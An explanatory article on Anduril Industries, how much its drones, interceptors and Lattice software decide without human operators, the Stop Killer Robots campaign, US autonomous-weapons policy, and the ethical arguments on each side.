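# Anduril Industries and the campaign against lethal autonomous weapons

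## The company, the campaign and the meaning of "autonomous weapon"

Anduril Industries is an American arms company that builds drones, missiles, submarines and the software that links them. Its critics include Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. These are, roughly, weapons that pick out and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners cite Anduril as a leading example of what they oppose.

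Anduril is criticised in this dispute, but it is not the main target. Much of the campaign's work concerns states, because only states can make a treaty. The treaty would cover a class of weapons that many companies make. An argument against that class applies to Anduril only if the company's products belong to it, which depends on what the products do and on whose definition one uses.

### Anduril

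Palmer Luckey, the creator of the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset, founded Anduril in April 2017 with Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen. Stephens and Schimpf had both worked at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, and Stephens had since joined Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that was Anduril's first investor. Schimpf is chief executive.

Arms makers have traditionally waited for a government to specify a weapon and pay for its development. Anduril tends to build first, with investors' money, and then look for a buyer. Its engineers took a single weekend to come up with a drone that rams other drones. The company sent the Pentagon a video of a working prototype and got a small order for testing. Campaigners therefore have reason to look at the company as well as its customers, because Anduril's engineers can decide how much a weapon does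 without its operator before any army has written a requirement. The army still decides whether to buy the weapon and how to use it.

Anduril's early customers were US border officials, who tried out its surveillance towers, and the British Royal Navy, which bought its Lattice software in 2019. Lattice merges sensor data, classifies objects, and directs vehicles and weapons. The US Defense Department is now among the company's largest customers, according to *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026), and in October 2026 Anduril announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion. China imposed sanctions on the company in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

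Anduril has about 7,000 employees and had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025. Investors expect it to grow much larger, and a funding round in May 2026 valued it at $61 billion. In July, Jeans and Wang (2026) reported in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* that it was negotiating at a valuation comparable to those of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, two of the biggest American arms makers. In October the company let current and former employees sell shares at a price that implied a valuation of $90 billion, or about forty times the previous year's revenue. Dina reports that Schimpf described the company's task as "a massive, unprecedented ramp in defense production". If he succeeds, Anduril's choices about autonomy will affect a great many weapons.

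### What the campaign asks for

Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013. One of its founders was PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that also studies the companies involved. In its early years the coalition called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and set rules for all the others.

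The ban on targeting people would apply however well the weapon works. A drone that could always tell a soldier from a farmer would still be illegal if it chose to attack the soldier by itself. An autonomous interceptor that attacks only missiles or other drones could remain legal, provided its users kept to limits on such things as where and for how long it operates. The coalition is not asking governments to ban drones, software that helps an army sort through video, or any company.

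Several governments, including those of the United States and Russia, have opposed a ban. They hold that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is enough. It already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

### Where the person stands

Most of the vocabulary in this debate describes a person's role in an attack. A loitering munition, for example, is a drone with a warhead that can wait over an area and then dive into a target. Suppose an army sends one to circle above a road where it expects an enemy air-defence truck. The drone's camera has to find a vehicle. Then a person or a computer has to identify it as the air-defence truck and not a civilian lorry, and decide to attack it now, before the drone strikes.

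With a human *in the loop*, software may find and identify the target, but the drone cannot strike until a person has approved that particular attack. With a human *on the loop*, the software can carry out all four steps while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is busy with six other drones or the enemy has jammed the radio, the attack goes ahead in the second arrangement but not in the first. An operator can also send the drone off with nobody watching, which people sometimes call human *out of the loop*.

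An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both the on-the-loop drone and the unwatched one meet that definition. The word *lethal* narrows it to weapons meant to kill people. A person launches the drone in every version of the story, but the versions differ in how much that person has decided by then. The person may have chosen a specific truck, or may have launched the drone to attack any air-defence truck that comes down the road in the next hour.

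The campaigners' standard is *meaningful human control*, which does not correspond exactly to the loop categories. It requires a person to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to decide on the use of force, limit it and answer for it. An operator who approves forty strikes an hour from blurred thumbnails is in the loop but might not meet this standard. A naval officer who switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes, in open water and against incoming missiles only, might meet it without approving a single shot. Campaigners therefore want rules for the weapons they would not ban, and they do not consider a company's assurance that a human is in the loop sufficient.

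Nobody has specified how much understanding or time the standard requires. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the standard as ambiguous as the phrase the Pentagon uses instead.

### One drone, two labels

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition, and national definitions can differ widely. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* recounts that in 2011 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon could qualify, and the article questions whether a state would want one that did. A government can therefore oppose "autonomous weapons" under a definition like the old British one without giving up any weapon it owns. The American definition is close to the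 one given above and, read literally, includes the automatic guns that have protected warships from missiles since around 1980.

Even under a single definition, the same weapon can count as autonomous or not. The Pentagon calls a weapon *semi-autonomous* if it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and *autonomous* if it selects targets itself. An autonomous weapon that also lets an operator step in and halt the attack is *operator-supervised*, the Pentagon's version of a human on the loop.

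These categories describe how a weapon operates as much as the weapon itself. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons meet more than one of the definitions, depending on their operating mode. Its example is a system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Tan finds that Anduril's Altius, a small drone launched from a tube, can also fit either label. Whether the Altius is an autonomous weapon therefore depends on what its operator told it to do and what else its software would have allowed.

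The Pentagon's phrase "specific target group", which it illustrates with a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, is also hard to apply. Tan imagines a battle in which reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of tanks and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it twenty minutes later. The attack looks semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation, the software is arguably selecting the targets, and it becomes unclear how far the commander who approved the original attack is responsible for what the swarm hits. The weapon may therefore no longer count as semi-autonomous once the tanks scatter, even though no one has modified it.

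### What US policy requires

The American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the department last made a substantial revision in January 2023. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains, so recent documents use both names.)

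The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop or define "appropriate". The vagueness is deliberate. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. That is a fair point about weapons as different as a ship's gun and an armed drone, but leaving the term undefined also makes it hard to name anything that would clearly breach the rule.

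The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the misperception that it does is widespread both inside and outside the Defense Department. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision to reporters, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense.

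The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it. They must also approve a modified version if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets differ substantially from what they approved before. That requirement could matter a good deal for a company whose weapons change through software updates. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the senior review, as are some supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles. A drone's classification therefore determines whether senior Pentagon officials must review it.

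Outsiders can seldom check how this works in practice. The department has said little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Tan reads current policy as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapons in the field and knows of no contrary reports, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying any. This lack of disclosure is not evidence that Anduril has or has not sold the United States a fully autonomous weapon for attack.

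On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether a new version has taken effect, so the rules described above, which come from the 2023 version, may be out of date.

The memorandum leaves the direction of the rewrite fairly open. Its stated aim is to speed up the military's use of AI. It also holds commanders accountable and requires that AI systems be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That seems closer to having a person on the loop than in it, though the definition covers all military AI and may not have been written with weapons in mind. The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

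Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the existing procedures keep these weapons within geographic limits and let people terminate their use. He warned that a hasty rewrite with weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. One specialist who spoke to Breaking Defense, however, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum and thought it sensible for the policy to keep up with the technology.

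Some members of Congress want to set rules for autonomous weapons themselves rather than leave them to the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would write requirements for human judgment and testing into law. A Senate committee has since approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of the annual defense bill, while the House version is thinner and defers more to the department, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. When the association wrote about the Senate text in July, it was unclear whether it would become law. A statute would prevent a defense secretary from rewriting the rules on his own, which he can do in 90 days if they are only in a directive.

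## What Anduril's weapons decide and what their operators decide

Anduril says a person orders every attack by its Bolt-M, Anvil and Roadrunner-M. The three weapons differ in how much the software does before that order and in whether anyone can cancel it. The company has explained much less about the Fury, an uncrewed combat aircraft still in testing.

### Bolt-M

Bolt-M is a quadcopter loitering munition that fits in a backpack. It has a range of about 12 miles, can fly for about 40 minutes and carries a warhead of up to three pounds. Anduril says its typical targets include soldiers on foot, light vehicles and trenches. The US Marine Corps has ordered more than 600 for $23.9 million, for delivery between February 2026 and April 2027.

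Anduril breaks the Bolt-M drone operator's job into four decisions: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. According to *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective*, an article by the defence news site TWZ on the drone's 2024 launch, the operator plots a route on a touchscreen and the drone flies it. She watches video from its daylight and infrared cameras and draws a box around anything she may want to attack, which the drone then follows. She can make the drone hang back where the target is unlikely to see or hear it, then choose the angle of attack and how the warhead will detonate. When she orders the strike, the drone flies itself into the target.

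So far, a human is in the loop in a fairly full sense. The operator has found the target on video, decided what it is and chosen to attack it, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. But the software may do more than the four decisions suggest. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, an online reference work, lists automatic target detection as well as tracking for Bolt-M, so the drone may flag a vehicle before the operator notices it. It can also keep following a target that passes out of sight, according to a reprint of the company's announcement, *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M Drones*. If a truck drives under some trees and a truck comes out the other side, the software has to work out whether it is the same one, though the operator can check before ordering the strike.

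Once the operator has ordered a strike, she may not be able to call it off. If the radio link fails during the attack, the drone carries on using its own camera and guidance. Anduril advertises this as a feature, and it is useful because a drone diving towards the ground often loses its signal behind hills or buildings, and many vehicles now carry jammers. But nobody can stop a cut-off drone if a civilian car pulls up beside the target in the last few seconds. The capability did not originate with Anduril. TWZ notes that the Switchblade, an American loitering munition more than a decade old, also flies itself to a target once a person has designated it. TWZ writes that the operator of Anduril's drone can intervene "at least till the attack order is finalized", which leaves it unclear whether she can call off the dive when the link is still working. Anduril also does not appear to have disclosed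 whether the drone would wait, land, fly home or do something else if it lost contact *before* the strike order.

In TWZ's *Inside Anduril’s Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program*, Dan Leighton, who manages the product line, gave the company's fullest public account of what the drone and its operator each decide. He said that an operator who decides the target is a civilian can fly the drone back, disarm it and return it to her backpack. He described autonomy as a way to "help bridge comms gaps" that still leaves a person "in the loop for the key critical choices". He declined to discuss what the drone can kill or where it has been used.

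### Anvil and Roadrunner-M

Anvil is a quadcopter that rams other small drones. A version called Anvil-M carries explosives. At a Marine Corps base, radar, cameras and other sensors pick up an approaching drone, and Lattice merges their data into a *track*, a record of one object's position over time. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) describes Anvil as following the track autonomously and intercepting "with human operator command". According to Anduril's announcement of the explosive version, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Announces Anvil-M Munition Variant Of Interceptor* (2023), the interceptor flies out and sends back video so that a person can identify the drone.

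In the Marines' description, the operator acts "once a track has been designated as hostile", but it is unclear whether a person or Lattice designates it. If Lattice does, the operator starts from its conclusion and checks the video for reasons to doubt it. The description also does not cover a lost link or an order to abort after the intercept command. In a test at Yuma, Arizona, on 10 March 2026, the system destroyed several kinds of small drone, but the Marines did not publish the number of attempts or misses.

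A mistaken strike by Anvil would usually destroy a drone. Roadrunner-M, a small jet with an explosive warhead, could do more harm. It is meant to intercept drones, cruise missiles and, according to FlightGlobal, "some conventional aircraft", which may have people aboard.

Anduril's Roadrunner-M is the best example of automation giving a person more time. An air-defence crew with an ordinary missile has to identify an aircraft before firing, because the missile cannot return. Roadrunner-M can take off at the first sign of a possible threat and follow the aircraft while the operator identifies it. If the aircraft is harmless, the weapon flies back and lands. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Anduril Debuts Twin-Jet Autonomous Aircraft for Combatting Aerial Threats*, which reprints the company's release, calls this an increase in the operator's "engagement decision space".

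The more weapons the operator is watching, the less of that time she has for each decision. According to the same announcement, as quoted by the blog Isegoria, one person can launch and supervise multiple squadrons. Two extra minutes is a real gain when she has one aircraft to look at, but with twelve it gives her only ten seconds for each. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* confirms that Roadrunner-M attacks on an operator's command and can return if she aborts. Anduril does not appear to have said what happens if the link fails while the weapon is on its way to the target.

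### Fury

The Fury, which the US Air Force calls the YFQ-44A, is a jet about 20 feet long that would fly alongside crewed fighters and carry air-to-air missiles. Cushman reports in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* that its first flight, on 31 October 2025, was semi-autonomous. An aircraft can take off, navigate and land by itself and still need a person's approval to fire each missile, so demonstrations of autonomous flight reveal little about how it would attack.

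Anduril has said little about how the Fury would attack. Jason Levin, the executive in charge, told Breaking Defense (2025) that his team had begun fitting weapons and planned a first live shot for 2026, but he declined to give specifics about the tests. The company has not disclosed who would identify an enemy aircraft, who would approve the shot, who could cancel it, or what the Fury would do without a radio link.

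Which decisions the Fury makes may also change with its software. *US Air Force drone swaps AI software midflight* describes a test in which the aircraft flew on Hivemind, a program from the company Shield AI, and then switched to Lattice in mid-air. The Air Force wants to be able to change suppliers this way. A statement about what the Fury decides therefore holds only for one program and one set of permissions, and an outsider could not tell by looking at the aircraft which it was running.

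### What Lattice puts in front of the operator

Lattice supplies much of the information an operator has when she gives an order. Janes, a defence publisher, describes a base-defence version that alerts the operator to threats and offers "options for mitigation or engagement". The US Army chose Lattice for counter-drone fire control in November 2025, according to the OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025).

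Anduril publishes documentation for programmers who want to connect their own systems to Lattice. Its *Sample apps* explains that every object on the Lattice map has a set of attributes, which can come from automated sensors, other military networks or a person. An instruction to a drone or other machine is called a *task*, and according to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, either an operator or connected software can create one. So a person can be involved at each step, but not every step requires one. Anduril's *Principles* says the company's first surveillance towers already sorted suspected threats "independent of a human operator".

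Anduril's demonstration program *Auto Reconnaissance* watches for any object not marked as friendly that comes within five miles of one of the user's own vehicles. When it finds one, it labels the object "suspicious" and sends the vehicle to investigate without human approval. The program uses simulated objects and no weapons, so it is not evidence that Lattice ever fires by itself. The label "suspicious" means only that the object is nearby and that nobody has marked it as friendly, but an operator who came to the screen a minute later might reasonably think that a person or image-recognition software had found something wrong with it.

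The same operator might be in charge of a base's defences. A red symbol appears on her screen, already marked hostile, with a suggested interceptor beside it. The object will arrive in forty seconds. She has a small, shaky video and cannot see what the software filtered out. If she refuses and is wrong, people on the base may die. She is formally in the loop because the interceptor will not attack without her approval, but most of the judgment was made when the object was labelled hostile, before she saw it.

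An opinion article in the Columbus Free Press argues that authorisation under Lattice risks becoming "a procedural checkbox", and treats this as the purpose of the design. The worry is fair, but the claim about purpose goes too far, because the same software can make approval better informed. At Lanternfish, a naval exercise in 2026, a sonar contact reached a Navy operator's screen within seconds, according to a company release in Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026). Nobody had to raise the alarm, which left more time to respond. Leighton argues similarly that a Bolt-M operator can spend time "interrogating the target" that the pilot of a cheap hand-flown attack drone would spend steering.

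Which effect is stronger probably depends on the number of targets, the time available and how the army sets up the screen. An experiment could settle this for a given product by giving trained operators some wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject. Anduril does not appear to have published such an experiment.

### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

Much of the public evidence on how well Anduril's products work comes from two news stories. The Wall Street Journal published *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* on 27 November 2025, and Reuters published *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* the next day.

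The Journal's most serious case was a software failure in May 2025, when the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. According to the extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their commands, idled and became a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that stopped at more than a dozen. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that the boats had a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed.

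This was a failure of autonomy, but not of targeting. The boats stopped, as a designer would normally want when a machine cannot interpret its orders, and RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* describes them as entering a fail-safe mode. The sailors' complaint about the company's guidance seems to me more troubling than the fault, because an operator's control over a weapon depends on the supplier accurately describing how it behaves.

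Most of the other test failures look like hardware problems. A Fury's engine was damaged during a ground test in August 2025. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, which defends the company, mentions a nail that damaged an engine, presumably in the same test. When a Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter, spun out of control near soldiers in Germany in January 2025, Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. The two crashes that Reuters uncovered are harder to classify because neither Reuters nor Anduril gave a cause. In November 2025, an Air Force plane released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test.

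The fire also came from a test, in which an interceptor crashed in Oregon in August 2025 and burned 22 acres, according to The Daily Upside. Luckey called the coverage absurd. As summarised in TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025), he said that the fire covered 0.0002% of the test site and that Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, has more than 200 fires a year. The comparison with Camp Pendleton is reasonable, but the percentage is odd because it implies that the site covers about 11 million acres, roughly a sixth of Oregon. He may have been counting the airspace. The fire has no obvious bearing on whether the interceptor can tell one drone from another.

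In Ukraine the main problem was jamming. Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones early in the war, and Russian interference with satellite navigation threw them off course. The roughly 100 Altius drones it sent in 2023 often lost contact and failed to strike their targets, according to RazomUA, and Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024. Anduril concedes that both models struggled at first. It says that jamming left many drones in the war with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent, and that it redesigned the Ghost in response. Britain's defence ministry, however, told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with a later delivery of Altius drones, and Luckey has claimed that the Altius destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment.

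Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want more autonomy in their drones. A drone that needs its operator's signal until impact is useless once the enemy blocks the signal. Letting the drone finish the attack alone solves that problem, but it also takes away the operator's last chance to stop the attack.

In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes at length the company's general answer, which is that it learns by failing. More than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and Anduril accuses reporters of picking out a handful that went badly. It also points to an Army brigade that flew the Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties. Learning by failing is a good defence of the Fury, which is a prototype, but a weaker one of the Altius, which Anduril had already sold to Ukraine and Taiwan and described as ready for battle. The company told Reuters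 that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not say how those flights turned out, and Reuters could not establish how many had failed.

In a more recent loss, outside testing, Iran claimed on 8 September 2026 to have captured an American underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. It was an older Anduril Dive-LD that was already "dead in the water", according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*. Because the cause of the loss is unknown, it is not evidence for or against autonomy.

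### How often would the software be wrong?

None of these reports describes an Anduril weapon attacking the wrong object. Peter Asaro, a spokesman for Stop Killer Robots, has asked how often systems like these misidentify what they detect. Anduril does not appear to have published that rate for Lattice or any of the weapons above.

A single accuracy rate would not show how often the software's flags are wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 10 of them are military. If the software catches 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others, its maker could truthfully advertise that it classifies 98% of vehicles correctly. But it would flag about 9.5 military vehicles and 19.8 civilian ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

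The share of flags that are wrong depends on the mix of traffic. On a front line where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same software will flag 475 of those and 10 civilian ones, so only about 2% of its flags will be wrong. Software that works well in a tank battle could therefore be dangerous on a road full of refugees.

The operator matters just as much. If she approves every flag on the first road, all 20 wrongly flagged civilian vehicles remain in danger. If she has time to study each flag and rejects four fifths of the mistakes, that number falls to about four.

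Anduril or the Pentagon would have to publish test results to replace the invented numbers with real ones. These would need to include how often the software recognises each kind of object, how often it mistakes something else for it, the number of trials and the mix of objects in them. The tests would need to cover darkness, smoke, decoys and jamming, and the publisher would need to identify the software version, since an update could change the results. For Bolt-M, the data should include how often the drone switches to a different object after losing sight of its target. Tests with operators would have to record how many wrong recommendations the operators rejected and how long they had to decide.

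Armies have a reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knew which decoys worked would build more of them. They could let independent testers see the details and publish only the overall error rates.

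## The moral case against Anduril and the replies

Publishing good error rates would not end the dispute, because many campaigners object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. Anduril's executives think this gets the ethics backwards, and Palmer Luckey often explains why with a story about a land mine.

### The mine and the school bus

In a talk at Pepperdine University in autumn 2024, Luckey complained that America's adversaries had a good sound bite in the claim that a robot should never decide who lives and dies. He asked where the "moral high ground" was in a land mine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. TechCrunch reported the talk, and Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide* reprints much of its article. Luckey used the land mine example again in a TED talk in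 April 2025. According to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*, he added that it is much too late to keep autonomous weapons out of war, because armed forces have used them for decades, such as missiles that home in on enemy radars and guns that protect ships.

One Slashdot reader replied under the article that mines are a poor standard because most countries have agreed not to use them. More than 160 states joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, though the United States, Russia and China never did. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia, and all five were out by the end of February 2026.

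The convention does not ban the mine in Luckey's story, so the reply is not quite right. A mine meant for tanks is an anti-vehicle mine, which armies can still lawfully use. If an army is going to bury one anyway, everyone should want it to spare the school bus. Campaigners can agree with this, because the treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants might still allow a mine that attacked only tanks, with limits on where armies place it and how long it stays active.

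The story also compares a smart machine with a dumb one. Anduril's weapons generally have a person watching, so the relevant comparison for these weapons is between software alone and software with a person. If Anduril took the strike decision away from the Bolt-M's operator, the drone would see no better, and there would be one less chance to notice the school bus.

Luckey's other examples show that armies have long accepted some autonomy, but not how much more is acceptable. A ship's gun fires at fast objects heading for the ship, usually over open water. A drone looking for fighters in a town would have to tell a rifle from a shovel, and a surrendering man from one who is not.

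### "Inferior technology"

On Fox News in December 2025, Luckey made the same argument without the example of the mine. He said that killing is too morally fraught not to use the best technology available, and that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", according to Thubron's *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*. The argument has some merit, because a general who turned down a more accurate weapon to keep his own conscience clean would struggle to justify the additional deaths to the families of those killed.

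The word "inferior" is a problem because it presupposes that the software is better. The software may be better at finding tanks in a desert but worse at judging a crowd, and outsiders cannot tell without error rates from Anduril.

The best technology may also include a person. Christian Brose, Anduril's president, told Douthat (2026) in the interview *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* that analyses by the company and the government had found humans and machines more effective together than alone. He was discussing pilots who fly with robotic aircraft such as the Fury. If the same is true of choosing targets, Luckey's principle is a reason to keep the human operator.

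Even if software acting alone killed fewer civilians, someone would have to answer for the ones it killed. When an operator approves a strike on the wrong car, a court can ask what she saw and why she went ahead. If the software picked the car, the operator may only have chosen the area, her commander may have relied on good test results, and the programmers never saw the road. Each of them may have acted reasonably. An army could make the commander answer for everything the weapon does, but it might then punish him for a mistake he could not have foreseen.

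Some critics also object on grounds of dignity, and better software would not satisfy them. They hold that only someone who understands what it means to end a life should decide to end one. On this view, an army that lets a program match people to a target description treats those people as objects. Anyone who accepts this has to consider whether it would still hold if the program saved lives.

### Real soldiers and ideal machines

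Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, published a long defence of autonomous weapons in the Harvard National Security Journal in 2023. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, an ethicist, answered him in the journal's online edition. Their dispute is about autonomous weapons in general, but several of Luckey's arguments resemble Heller's.

According to Schwarz and Renic's *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Heller accuses critics of treating an autonomous weapon as if it were a person. He argues that the weapon makes no moral decision because people determine in advance what kinds of target it will attack. Schwarz and Renic agree that the weapon is not a moral agent, but they consider that the problem, because something that cannot understand killing replaces the human being who used to make the judgment. They add that Heller admits nobody can know beforehand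 every target the weapon will engage.

Heller replies that soldiers have long killed people they could not identify, as in "reconnaissance by fire", when troops shoot into a place where the enemy may be hiding. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier still understands that he may be taking a life, and can take responsibility for it. That seems only a partial answer. His understanding matters a great deal if it sometimes makes him hold his fire, but if he shoots anyway, it is hard to see what dignity it gives the person he hits.

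Heller argues more broadly that people are bad at obeying the law of armed conflict. He says they are overconfident, they stereotype, and they see what they expect to see, so "humans are the problem, not the solution". Schwarz and Renic are strongest when they check his evidence that machines would do better. One of his accuracy figures, 94.78%, came from an object-recognition company's marketing material. Another, "nearly 95%", came from a promotional video for a device that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Heller had compared real soldiers with an ideal machine, since neither figure shows how software would perform in smoke, against an enemy trying to fool it.

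He also argues, without relying on those figures, that an objection based on duty or dignity would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic reply that nobody can add up the harms and benefits of war so neatly, and then argue at length that the machines would not deliver the benefits anyway. But someone who holds the dignity view still has to say what follows if they do. If software would spare ten civilians a month whom soldiers now kill, then forbidding it means those ten still die. A person can accept those deaths as a consequence of the ban, much as many people would forbid torture even where it worked.

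Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will outperform soldiers morally "an article of faith". Their own claim that these weapons could make war more brutal is also a prediction, and part of their evidence on computer vision is a 2020 review, which is old for this field. They cite reporting on Project Maven, a Pentagon targeting program, in which people could approve as many as 80 targets an hour. This is good evidence that human approval can become a formality, but weaker evidence about what would happen without it, because people still approved Maven's targets.

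### What Anduril has promised

Luckey said in Sydney in August 2022 that Anduril would always have a "human in the loop", according to Julia Scott-Stevenson, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney. He said the company's software made no life-or-death decisions "without a person who's directly responsible for that happening". Earlier that evening he had described future wars in which billions of robots might act together, too many for people to pilot individually. Scott-Stevenson found the two statements hard to reconcile. A person can approve a robot's attack without piloting it, but billions of robots would also need a great many approvals.

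Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens made a similar assurance in 2023. He told the journalist Kara Swisher that the company's technology helps people make the right decisions, with an "accountable, responsible party in the loop" wherever a decision could be lethal. Their conversation, *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (On With Kara Swisher, 2023), also covered Saint Augustine, an early source of just war theory. Stephens returned to that theory in *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory* (Sourcery).

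Just war theory covers when a country may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. It requires soldiers to spare civilians, so it would favour autonomous weapons if they did this best. But Schwarz and Renic point out that much of the tradition assumes a human agent, so the theory does not clearly support either side.

The company's position became less clear after Luckey's talk at Pepperdine. When TechCrunch asked for an explanation, Shannon Prior, a spokesperson, said Luckey had not meant that robots should kill people on their own, and that he was worried about "bad people using bad AI". But she also said Stephens had not meant that a human should always make the decision, only that someone should be accountable. These are very different promises, because a commander who sends out a drone to attack any air-defence truck it finds is accountable for the result even though he does not approve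 each strike.

Since then Anduril's executives have mostly defended the weaker promise. At TED, Luckey said "I love killer robots" and proposed judging each use separately, by asking whether it is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility. In May 2026 Douthat asked Brose for the company's core principles on what machines may do by themselves. Brose pointed to existing law, policy and military doctrine. When Douthat asked whether current policy allows a lethal autonomous weapon, Brose answered, "You're not not allowed to do that."

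Brose did suggest some limits. He expects a much higher bar for weapons that hunt people than for those that stop incoming missiles, and he expects the military to test both rigorously. He could also imagine using lethal autonomous weapons inside declared "areas of active hostilities", after the military had warned ships and aircraft to stay away. That might work in the open ocean, but people in a city often have nowhere to go, and civilians who remain in a war zone keep their legal protection.

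The company's position has therefore moved from keeping a person in the loop to holding a person accountable. Anduril could argue that it always meant accountability, since Luckey spoke of a "directly responsible" person even in 2022, but most of his audience would have heard a promise that someone approves each attack. Its products seem to have changed less than its language. By its own account, for example, an operator still orders every Bolt-M strike, but the company no longer promises that one always will.

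Others in the industry disagree. Days before the Pepperdine talk became news, Brandon Tseng of Shield AI, whose software has flown the Fury, told TechCrunch that American weapons would never be fully autonomous. "No one wants that," he said. Joe Lonsdale, an Anduril investor, thought it was wrong to treat autonomy as a yes-or-no question, and compared it to a dial that policymakers could set differently for different circumstances.

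### Deterring China

Anduril's executives also argue that autonomous weapons could prevent a war. Brose (2024), in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, told a House committee that war games suggest the United States would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of fighting China. By one estimate he cited, China has more than 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity. The Pentagon's budget request for 2024 included 34 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Brose thinks only cheaper, more autonomous weapons can make up the shortfall in time, and that China is less likely to attack Taiwan if it expects a long and costly fight. The war with Iran has since strengthened his point about stockpiles, because American forces fired about eight years' production of Tomahawks in the first days and weeks of the war, according to public reports he cited to Douthat.

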